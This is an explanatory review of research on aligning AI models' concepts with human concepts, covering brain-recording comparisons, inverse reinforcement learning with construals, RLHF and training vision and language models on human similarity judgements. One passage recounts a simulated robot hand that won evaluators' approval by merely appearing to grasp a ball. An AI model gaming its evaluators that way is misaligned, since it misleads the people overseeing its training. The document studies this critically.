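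To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a "model" that contained no language. It assigned similar numbers to nearby items in the same passage and unrelated numbers to items in different passages. With shuffled data, it predicted the brain recordings at least as well as GPT-2 XL. When the researchers held out whole passages for testing, its score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but remained above zero.

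Whole-passage testing removes that problem but not every confound. The researchers therefore built a second simple model from an item's position in its passage, sentence or story and the rate at which words appeared. For the passages, they also added GloVe's static word embeddings. They then calculated how much of the variation explained by GPT-2 XL each simple model could also explain:

| Recordings | Closeness in time (shuffled data) | Position and word rate (unshuffled data) |
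|---|---|---|
| 10 people reading passages, fMRI | over 80% | over 85% (with GloVe) |
| 5 people reading sentences, electrodes | over 50% | over 80% |
| 5 people listening to stories, fMRI | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the match between an untrained GPT-2 XL and the brain recordings in every dataset. The link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared once the researchers stopped shuffling the data and left out the static embeddings.

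The results also depended on which tokens' activations the researchers used. In the passage data, decoders significantly outperformed encoders in 51% of comparisons when the researchers used only the last token of each sentence, but in less than 10% when they averaged or summed all the tokens. An encoder can therefore appear less similar to the brain simply because of which tokens the researchers chose.

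Despite these results, the language models' match with the brain may still have something to do with meaning. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as readers build up the meaning, so a word's position may track real language processing. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't separate position from language processing in these recordings.

Their criticism also applies to fewer studies than it might seem. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its data. Nastase (2025), reviewing the preprint in *Open reviews*, warned readers not to dismiss the whole field. He pointed to a study with fMRI recordings from 100 people that found the link between word prediction and brain prediction without shuffling its data. Three small and rather unusual datasets can't overturn that result.

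Many researchers now hold out whole stories for testing and include word rate and speech sounds in the regression, so that they measure only what a language model adds. Others compare models trained on different material. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations with fMRI recordings were specific to models trained on human language and persisted when fewer numbers represented each item. But Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter controls, and none of the language-model representations tested met the full standard. The two findings are compatible, because a model might need training on human language to match the brain but still match it through fairly simple properties of words.

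### When word order changes who did what

Researchers can also write sentences that rule out confounds. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) started from sentences such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which uses the same words to describe a very different event. In other versions, they replaced a word or added details such as a time or place.

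The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. Thirty people read each sentence up to four times in a powerful fMRI scanner and answered occasional questions to show that they were paying attention. Separately, 502 people rated online how similar in meaning pairs of sentences were. The researchers used RSA to compare both kinds of data with several models. One averaged the static embeddings of a sentence's words and ignored their order. Two others explicitly represented sentence structure. The "hybrid" model compared word embeddings role by role (who acted, what they acted on, and so on), and the "graph" model linked the parts of a sentence in a network.

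Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with activity in the brain's language areas. Most of these pairs have different words, so a model can tell them apart without any grammar. The 918 pairs from within the same set share many words, and the results for those were very different:

| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
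| Average of word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five language models (average) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |

Sentences with swapped roles tended to be more similar in the language models than in the brain recordings or the human ratings. The models did better than the averaged embeddings, which suggests they are somewhat sensitive to structure, but worse than the hybrid model. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found that human similarity judgements differed from the sentence representations of four language models in a test of who did what to whom.

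The order of the first three models is credible because Fodor and colleagues predicted it before the experiment and it held in both kinds of data. It also held after controlling for sentence length and activity in the visual cortex, which was important because long sentences produced similar brain activity regardless of their meaning. But the best brain correlation was only 0.070, and the five language models were mostly small, specialised systems for representing sentences, not current chatbots. The researchers also tested every layer of Llama 3, and only two early layers had slightly positive correlations.

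More seriously, people's own ratings barely correlated with the brain activity for these 918 pairs. A model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would therefore have scored close to zero against the brain activity, below the hybrid model. The raters were not the people who were scanned, and they compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but the disagreement still makes it hard to treat the brain scores as a measure of whether a model understands sentences as people do.

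GPT-4's own answers also support a narrower conclusion. When the researchers asked it directly to rate the similarity of the 918 sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method. The hybrid model also relied on GPT-4 to identify who did what in each sentence. Fodor and colleagues accept that language models can represent these roles, but claim that the models don't combine them with word meanings into one representation of the sentence in the way the brain does.

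### What recordings add to people's answers

Brain recordings can show some of the steps in a person's thinking, whereas similarity ratings show only the result. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* reports that as people listened to a 30-minute podcast, their brain responses to each word unfolded in an order resembling that of a language model's layers. If this holds up, it is evidence that people and the model process words in a similar sequence, but it doesn't show that each step does the same job in both.

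Researchers can also change how well a model matches the brain and see what else changes. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text. They became worse at language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The paper concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for strong language ability. A simpler explanation is that brain responses to text depend on its meaning and grammar, so training a model to predict those responses badly removes information the tasks also need.

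In vision, evidence from brains often agrees with evidence from judgements. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the object similarities of 162 vision models into dimensions. Models with more of the dimensions that recur across models better predicted both the activity of macaque neurons and human similarity judgements. The word-order experiment shows that the two kinds of evidence can also disagree, in which case neither can substitute for the other.

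Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports. The recordings also cover a narrow range of people and situations. The review *Linguistics and human brain* notes that most participants are healthy young adults who passively read or listen, and that few experiments involve conversation.

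People's answers are more direct evidence than brain recordings for deciding whether to delegate decisions to a model. A hospital that wants to know whether a model and its doctors mean the same thing by "urgent" can give both the same cases and compare their answers. Scans of the doctors reading the word "urgent" wouldn't show which patients they would see first.

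## The argument that shared concepts must come before shared values

A hospital that checks whether a model and its doctors use the word "urgent" the same way assumes that shared concepts matter for good decisions. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) made the stronger argument that a system will learn the wrong values from people if it ignores their concepts. They tested this with a formal model, a simulation and an experiment.

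The argument starts from the claim that what people value depends on the concepts they use. A pedestrian who doesn't know that a painted strip of road is a bike lane can't want to keep out of the bike lane. Some values are hard even to state without the concept behind them. The speaker in *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, gives the example of *jeong*, a Korean word for a never-romantic attachment that takes time to grow and is more than liking but less than love. The speaker says that explaining it properly would mean explaining a lot about Korean culture.

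A system that learns values by watching people must also assume something about their concepts. Suppose someone waiting to cross a road stands in the bike lane. They may be trying to get hit by a bicycle if they know what the lane is for, but if they don't, their position reveals very little about what they want. Designers who never think about this still make an assumption, usually that the person sees the street as the system does.

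If that assumption is wrong, the system will infer the wrong values. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A system that assumed they knew would conclude that they didn't want the money.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

The formal version of the argument uses inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The program then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's actions and infers the reward function that would explain them. This can be more useful than copying the actions. For example, a system that infers a person's dislike of spinach from their meals at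 home can predict what they will avoid in a restaurant.

The inference follows Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R)·P(R) / P(ζ)

Here R is a possible reward function and ζ is the observed series of actions. P(R) is how plausible R was before the actions were observed, and P(ζ | R) is how likely someone with that reward function is to take those actions. To calculate P(ζ | R), most researchers assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(α × value of the action). The larger α is, the more reliably they choose the best action.

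Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two basic difficulties with inferring a reward function from behaviour. First, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, someone may take the stairs for exercise or because they fear lifts. Second, the method needs a model of how people turn their preferences into actions, and every usable model is partly wrong. Noisy rationality, for instance, treats mistakes as random, but someone who doesn't know about a shortcut will take the longer route every day.

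An invented example shows the effect. A walker takes a long route home past a gate that opens onto a shorter path. Before seeing this, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the walker dislikes the path. A walker who knows that the gate opens takes the long route with probability 0.95 if they dislike the path and 0.05 if they don't. An observer who assumes that the walker knows about the gate calculates

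P(dislikes the path | long route) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.68

If the walker takes the long route again the next day, this rises to 0.98.

### Adding the person's concepts to the model

Rane and colleagues add the person's view of the situation to the inference. A transition function, T, describes what each action would lead to. Standard methods assume that people plan with the true T. In the new model, people may plan with a simplified version, T̃, which leaves out things they haven't noticed or don't understand. Rane and colleagues call such a simplified view a construal. The observer knows the true T and infers the person's reward function and construal together:

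P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃)·P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

In the gate example, the walker's construal either includes a gate that opens or treats it as part of the fence. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the walker doesn't know, regardless of whether they dislike the path. A walker who doesn't know always takes the long route. The observer now has four possibilities to weigh:

| Walker | Prior probability | Chance of taking the long route | Product |
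|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, dislikes the path | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.057 |
| Knows, doesn't dislike it | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.027 |
| Doesn't know, dislikes the path | 0.04 | 1 | 0.040 |
| Doesn't know, doesn't dislike it | 0.36 | 1 | 0.360 |

The products add up to 0.484, and the two rows in which the walker dislikes the path account for 0.097 of that. The probability of dislike is therefore 0.20, not 0.68. A second long walk barely changes that figure (0.21), because someone who doesn't know about the gate would take the long route every time. An observer who assumes the walker knows about the gate would become more confident that the walker dislikes the path, even though the extra walk doesn't make that assumption any better.

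Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the damage. Let v be the total reward a system would earn in the real task by acting on what it had inferred, either with construals (InvCon) or without them (InvRL). Then

|v_InvCon − v_InvRL| ≤ [γ·|R|max / (1 − γ)²] · max‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and |R|max is the size of the largest reward. The last term is the largest difference between T and T̃ in the result of any one step, on a scale from 0 to 2. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk grows quickly as any of these increases.

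But the formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't show that the damage will be large. The limit is also too loose to be useful in cases like the gate. A walker who thinks an open gate is a fence is completely wrong about one step, so the last term is already 2. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula allows a gap of 180, but total rewards in such a task can't differ by more than 20. The evidence for a real problem therefore has to come from the simulation.

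Rane and colleagues explain the simulation's small mazes with a story about Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In some mazes, she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building. These buildings appeared as light blue "notches" in dark blue blocks. Simulated walkers either used the notches or treated each whole block as an obstacle.

The hardest case was a walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches. This walker could reach the pink square in only one of three mazes, so they went to pink once and yellow twice. A standard program wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the walker preferred yellow. A program that allowed for both construals correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the walkers understood the notches, the two programs did about equally well.

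The simulation shows that the error can happen, but not how common it is outside mazes built to produce it. It also tests only a narrow kind of concept. Someone who doesn't know that a particular gate opens still has the concept of a gate and is only missing a fact about that one. The formula could also describe a child who lacks the concept of volume, but the simulation didn't test such a case.

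### What people inferred from the same mazes

Rane and colleagues then gave 100 people the same task as the two programs. Participants watched replays of four simulated walkers, with names such as Janet and David, going through three mazes. They then marked two statements about each walker true or false: that the walker realised it could go through notches, and that it preferred the pink square to the yellow one.

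| Simulated walker | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |

In the hardest case, 70% of people answered correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but 30 people still gave the same wrong answer as the standard program. Across the four cases, people's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the program that considered construals and at 0.757 with the standard program's. Each correlation is based on only four points, so the difference is weak evidence. The hardest case is more informative because the two programs disagreed and most people agreed with the one that considered construals.

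The instructions also helped by telling participants that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a walker always picks the preferred colour if it seems accessible. The experiment therefore shows that most people can allow for another person's limited view when someone points it out, but not that they do so unprompted.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave participants less information in an earlier experiment, described in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They showed participants someone's route past several places to eat and asked them to explain it. One route was longer than necessary. The person might have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. When participants weren't told what the person knew, they offered a range of explanations,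 and a program that inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together captured that range.

### Does the system have to share the concept?

The program that did best in the mazes didn't share the walker's concepts, because it knew about the notches and reasoned about a walker who ignored them. The same is true of the observer who reached 0.20 in the gate example. A third observer does share the walker's belief that the gate is part of the fence. To this observer, the long route looks like the only way home, so the observer learns nothing from it and stays at 0.10. That estimate is reasonable for this walker, but the observer would misread walkers who know about the gate and could never tell anyone about the shortcut.

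So the formal model supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. To learn someone's values, a system has to model the person's concepts, but it doesn't have to adopt them. For example, when a patient says that antibiotics cure colds, a doctor can work out, without sharing that belief, that the patient wants to get better.

Rane and colleagues might accept this. They write that modelling construals gives the program and the person a shared conceptual framework, which suggests that they count successful modelling as a form of concept alignment. But in the other paper, *Concept Alignment*, they set a stronger requirement, that AI systems understand the world through the same concepts as people. Their reasons there concern communication and safety more than inferring values. They want words to mean the same thing in a conversation with an AI system as between people, and they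 expect systems with human concepts to make fewer bizarre mistakes.

Rane and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. According to them, the car had no concept of crossing a road anywhere but at a crosswalk. Modelling the pedestrian's view of the road wouldn't have helped a system that couldn't represent what the pedestrian was doing.

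In the mazes, the program always represented the whole maze, and the person's representation left something out. With a real system, the model may be the one that lacks a distinction people make. If people care about the difference between teasing and bullying and a model can't represent it, no reward function the model can express will match what they want. The model must be able to represent the distinctions that people's values depend on, even if it organises them differently or adds many of its own.

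### From mazes to language models

Language models learn values from text and then from feedback, not by watching people walk through mazes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

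This method has the same weakness, because people judge what they believe an answer is like. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A system that took this feedback literally would learn that people want the hand in front of the ball. It could learn that they want the ball grasped if it also accounted for what the judges believed.

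Lang and Forré describe an outcome by how strongly it has various features. They assume that its true worth to a person is the sum, over all the features, of

(actual strength of the feature) × (how much the person values it)

The person's feedback follows the same formula but uses the strength that the person believes each feature has. Suppose evaluators rate computer programs and never notice a security flaw. They treat the feature "has a flaw" as having zero strength in every program, so their ratings would be the same whether they hated flaws or loved them. If they spot a flaw in even one program, the system can learn from the ratings how much they dislike flaws, even if they miss a flaw in another, provided it knows what they believed about each program.

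Lang and Forré prove that a system can recover an evaluator's values without a complete list of the evaluator's concepts and beliefs, which nobody has. The system can do this if its own features "cover" the evaluator's and the feedback is varied enough to settle how much each feature matters. The system's features cover the evaluator's if some linear formula translates them into the evaluator's features and also gives the right beliefs about what the evaluator saw. The system's features can therefore be more numerous than the evaluator's and quite different from them. This result draws a precise distinction between sharing a person's concepts and modelling them, and it favours modelling.

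The proof assumes that values add up feature by feature. It also requires the system to reproduce both the evaluator's knowledge and their blind spots, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest telling a model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model, but they haven't tested either idea.

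Translating a model's features into human concepts also doesn't show that the model uses those concepts to make decisions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess model in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. If language models work similarly, one could represent what a person means by "fair" and still base its decisions on something else.

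Language models have a large advantage over the program in the mazes, because their training text is full of people explaining what they wanted, what they had misunderstood and what they would have done had they known. A language model might therefore consider that a walker doesn't know about a gate, even if no programmer had listed that possibility. The standard program in the simulation could not, so its failure may overstate the danger with language models.

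In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this. The first is that a model can use words correctly without sharing the human concepts behind them, as the "gavagai" argument shows. The second is that human feedback acts on a model's behaviour, and nobody knows exactly how the resulting changes affect its concepts, or whether they encourage human-like concepts at all. These are reasons for doubt rather than evidence of failure. Experiments provide more direct evidence. For example, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, 2024) compared models' similarity judgements with how well systems learned human values.

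*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a language model has no goals that could diverge from human values, and that misalignment is instead a mismatch between the model's outputs and what people expect them to mean. Accepting this account means giving up the idea that people and models can share values, but the practical concern about concepts remains. If a model labels a case "routine" and a nurse takes the word in its usual sense, the patient may wait too long whether or not the model has goals.

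### Learning concepts and values together

The formal model infers concepts and values together, not concepts first as the word "prerequisite" suggests, and the evidence for each depends on the other. In the mazes, the walker's one visit to the pink square showed a preference for pink. Given that preference, the best explanation for the two visits to yellow was that the walker did not know about the notches.

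The theory of construals also implies that values shape concepts. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, build on the same theory, in which people choose a construal by weighing how well it lets them act against how much they have to keep in mind:

value of a construal = expected reward from acting on it − number of objects in it

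A driver overtaking another car keeps track of that car and any car in the passing lane, but ignores a car parked at the roadside because it doesn't affect the plan. A driver looking for a parking space would take the parked car into account. Both drivers have the same general concept of a parked car, but what they take into account depends on what they want, so an observer can't work out what a driver is taking into account first and the driver's goal afterwards.

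*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a limit on learning both at once. The paper splits a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's wants into actions, including mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a walker who wants to get home and plans well acts exactly like one who wants to stay out and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. We couldn't tell which one we were watching even if we knew the walker's behaviour perfectly.

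Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because an explanation that reverses both a person's wants and their planning is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour alone.

Rane and colleagues make such an assumption, that people plan sensibly given what they have noticed. The result also depends on the prior probabilities, including the starting estimate of what people know. If the chance that the walker doesn't know about the gate is 5% instead of 40%, the probability that they dislike the path rises from 0.20 to 0.52. If the chance is 80%, the probability falls to 0.12.

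Banerjee and colleagues tested how far this approach scales. In a simple driving game, they simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, then had a standard program explain the driving as a liking for ice. Even the best version predicted the driver's behaviour poorly. It mostly avoided one of two icy patches that the driver had crossed about equally often, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal. So mistaking ignorance for preference can lead to bad predictions as well as wrong conclusions about what someone values.

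They then simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention, using ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Their method reliably recovered each driver's habits from about 12 minutes of driving. But the drivers were simulated, and the researchers told the program what the drivers wanted. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to future work to infer both attention and wants together in such scenes.

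Some researchers now treat alignment as something that continues while people use a system. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. *Concept Alignment* makes a similar point about concepts, which people constantly adjust to match one another's in conversation. On this view, a model needs enough common ground with people to begin, and a way to find and correct the remaining differences.

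Talking to the person is often the quickest way to do that. Here, telling the walker once that the gate opens is more informative than silently watching any number of further walks. If the walker still takes the long route the next day, the probability that they dislike the path rises from 0.20 to 0.83. If they go through the gate, it falls to 0.01.

In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) apply this idea to generative AI. Suppose someone asks for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the person replies "make it less childish", the system may change the wrong thing. Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system first show how it interpreted the request, by listing the qualities it treated as relevant, the choice it made for each, and which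 quality it gave priority. The person can then add "amount of text" to the list, or say that readability matters more than novelty.

Subramonyam and colleagues aim for enough agreement to do the task, without assuming that the system has human-like concepts. The person and the system could have quite different ideas of five-year-olds and still produce the right poster. Their examples, from teaching materials, creative coding and essay writing, show how people could repair a misunderstanding once they notice it. A person can see when a poster is wrong, but someone who receives only a model's verdict that a case is "not urgent" may have no reason to question what the model meant.

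## Experiments that bring a model's concepts closer to people's

Making a model's own concepts more human may not help it learn what people want, even if it has to understand their concepts to do so. Comparing existing models can't settle this, because the models that match people best also tend to be more capable in other ways. A better test gives a model extra training, part of which makes its concepts more human, and compares it with a copy that received the same training without that part. Some experiments don't include such a copy, so the gains they report may have other causes.

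### A U-shaped relation in vision models

An early result suggested that moderate agreement with people can be worse than very little. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, began with a theory about teaching. Alice sees a new object and tells Bob where it belongs by giving answers such as "it's more like a cat than a dog". Bob has his own sense of which things are alike, and with probability ε he would have given the opposite answer. The minimum number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/C, where

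C = 1 + ε·log₂ε + (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε)

If Alice and Bob disagree 10% of the time, Bob needs about twice as many answers as he would with perfect agreement. At 40% he needs about 34 times as many, and at 50% Alice's answers give him no information. At 90% he again needs about twice as many, because he can reverse whatever Alice says. The theory predicts a U shape, in which learners with high or very low agreement learn faster than those in the middle.

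The researchers compared 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The models closest to people were the best at learning new categories from a few examples each, and the models furthest from people did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested the models on unusual images:

| Test images | Five models closest to people | Five nearest the average | Five furthest from people |
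|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but they are between small groups of models. Across all 491 models, the correlation between performance on these images and a model's distance from average agreement was only 0.11 to 0.24 after adjusting for accuracy on ordinary photographs.

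The U shape also doesn't confirm the theory behind it. In the theory, the low point comes where Alice and Bob agree half of the time, but in the data the researchers put it at the average of the models they tested. A model below that average may still agree with people on more than half of the triplets, in which case reversing its answers wouldn't help. One family of models, BEiT, was very unlike people and very good at learning from few examples, so whatever makes BEiT good at this could explain some of the left side of the U.

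Agreement predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had judged. These results are correlational, so they can't show what would happen if someone made a particular model more human.

### Learning which actions people approve of

Wynn came closer to testing cause and effect, using human values. Suppose a household robot steals some sweets and its owner tells it off. The robot should conclude that shoplifting is wrong too, without having to try it, but whether it does depends on how similar it considers the two actions. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the robot predicts a new action's score by multiplying a known action's score by the similarity between the two. If stealing sweets scored −2 and the robot rates the similarity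 at 0.8, it predicts −1.6 for shoplifting and avoids it. If it rates the similarity at 0.1, it predicts −0.2, which is close to neutral, and may have to shoplift to learn that it is wrong.

In the experiment, simulated learners chose among 50 actions described in words. Each learner received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from a language model. In each of 1,000 rounds, it saw ten actions, picked one, and received a reward close to the score people had given that action. Scores below 50 counted as harmful. Learners whose tables were closer to people's own similarity judgements learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions and did better on actions they had never tried. The pattern held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

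The learners could change only how they mapped the table onto scores, so the tables clearly mattered, but their likeness to human judgements may not be the reason. A language model that represents the meaning of the descriptions more accurately will probably produce a table that is both closer to human judgements and more useful. People may also call theft and fraud similar partly because both are wrong. If so, a table that resembles their judgements already contains much of what the learner is supposed to learn.

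The benefit would still be real in that case, because a system that groups actions by how wrong people find them would need fewer lessons. But the claim would be narrower, since matching people on concepts such as lions and banjos might not help a system learn values. The mathematics also supports the narrower claim, because errors in the similarity between a new action and the known ones do more damage than errors in the similarities among the known ones. The match therefore matters most where a system has to generalise. The learners also chose from a ready-made list, whereas a real assistant would have to recognise that what it is about to do is stealing.

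### Training vision models on human judgements

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the models themselves, using the 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices about THINGS photographs. Training two models directly on those choices, the obvious method, nearly always left them worse at learning new categories than before. The choices cover only one photograph of each object, and the models seem to have learned them too narrowly.

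The researchers therefore started with a large image model, the "teacher", and adjusted its representations with a single linear formula so that they predicted human choices better. The teacher's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. The researchers then used the teacher to label ten million triplets of other photographs, and trained smaller "student" models to reproduce its answers and its degree of confidence in each. For comparison, they also trained students with the unadjusted teacher.

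To test the students, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows how often models agreed with the majority when the three pictures came from broadly different categories:

| Student model | Before training | After training by the unadjusted teacher | After training by the adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, which had learned from labelled photographs | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
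| DINOv2, which had learned from photographs without labels | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, which had learned from pictures and their captions | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The human adjustment made a large difference here. Before training, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The trained students also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 61.3% on the same kind of triplet. The adjustment added less for finer distinctions within a category, where ViT-B, for example, reached 57.0% with the unadjusted teacher and 60.0% with the adjusted one.

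A separate check suggests that the student models had learned something about meaning. The researchers found pairs of pictures whose similarity scores differed most between the two versions of ViT-B and asked 49 people how similar the contents of each pair were. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from the human-adjusted version and at −0.12 with those from the other version.

The training also improved the models' performance on other tasks. With only one labelled example of each category, the trained student models did better than the original models in 32 of 40 comparisons. They were also better at recognising, for example, a poodle as a dog when the training pictures had shown only other breeds. On photographs that classifiers usually get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

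Most of the gain in learning from one example came from having a strong teacher, whether or not that teacher had been adjusted using human similarity judgements. Students of the adjusted teacher did better than students of the unadjusted one in 80 of 110 comparisons, usually by a small amount. The effect was statistically reliable, so the human judgements did improve the models, but by much less than a comparison with the original models would suggest.

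The evidence that the human data made models more robust to unusual images is less direct. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that some students overtook their teacher on one of the tests with unfamiliar subtypes, which suggests that they learned something from people as well as from the teacher. But SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on several robustness tests and got worse on others, so the benefit may shrink as models improve on their own.

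### Human dimensions for a multimodal model

Because language models can put reasons into words, they can also be trained on explanations. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models both which item people pick as the odd one out and why. For each of 80,000 triplets, they removed one dimension at a time from the 66 in the human SPoSE embedding, such as "metallic" and "animal-related", to find the one whose removal changed the predicted choice most. A language model then wrote an explanation of the choice based on that dimension, and Qwen3-VL models learned to produce the explanation followed by the choice. They mixed in about 229,000 ordinary examples, such as picture captions, to keep the models from losing other skills.

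The table gives the results before and after training. MMMU uses images to test expert knowledge in many subjects, and MMBench is a broad test of image understanding.

| Model size | Human choices predicted | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 53.4% → 56.8% | 48.4% → 51.6% | 83.0% → 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.3% → 57.0% | 50.7% → 54.2% | 83.9% → 83.9% |
| 30 billion | 55.4% → 56.2% | 53.2% → 57.6% | 87.4% → 83.9% |

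The "before" figures for human choices come from models that reasoned step by step. When the same models had to answer immediately, they predicted only 37% to 41% of the choices. Reasoning first raised their agreement with people by 12 to 18 percentage points, and the training added only 1 to 5 more.

The higher MMMU scores are hard to attribute to human concepts, because about three-quarters of the training examples were unrelated to the odd-one-out task. A copy trained only on the unrelated examples would show how much the human dimensions contributed, but the table compares the trained models with the originals. The fall on MMBench is hard to attribute for the same reason. The 30-billion-parameter model lost 3.6 points there while gaining less than one point in agreement with people, which would be a poor trade for most users.

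It is also uncertain whether the explanations helped. Another AI model rated 93% of a sample as faithful to the intended dimension, but only 70% as logically valid and 55% as free of forced associations. E and colleagues argue that gains despite such flaws show the strength of their method, but the gains might equally come from the human choices alone. Training a copy on the choices without the explanations would settle this. The researchers instead compared their models with Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on many psychology experiments. Centaur predicted 52.0% of the choices, but it differs from their models in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the explanations.

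One result suggests that naming the right property isn't enough. When the researchers told the untrained 4-billion-parameter model which property had mattered most to people, its accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. People weigh several properties at once, so a model that relies on only one can pick the wrong object even if that property mattered most.

### Predicting concepts instead of words

A language model normally learns by predicting the exact next token. If the text says "These stickers can be placed anywhere", then "put" and "attached" count as mistakes, although they would mean much the same. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, changed the training so that any suitable synonym counts as correct. The penalty for a word becomes

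L = −log [p(t₁) + p(t₂) + … + p(tₙ)]

where t₁ to tₙ are the original word and its synonyms in that context. Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2 and its synonyms a combined probability of 0.3. The ordinary penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, while the new one is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The model no longer has to take probability away from "put" to reduce its penalty.

The researchers applied this to nouns, verbs and adjectives, and kept ordinary training for the other words. They gave a little extra training to nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained some models in the ordinary way on the same text, some with random words in place of the synonyms, and some in the ordinary way on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in.

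The concept-trained models' internal similarities between sentences matched human ratings better than those of any comparison model. The match improved as the researchers gave the new penalty more weight but worsened as they gave random words more weight, which is good evidence that the synonyms caused the improvement. The researchers used the human ratings only as a test, since each model's synonyms came from its own predictions, filtered by similarity or with an instruction-tuned version of the model.

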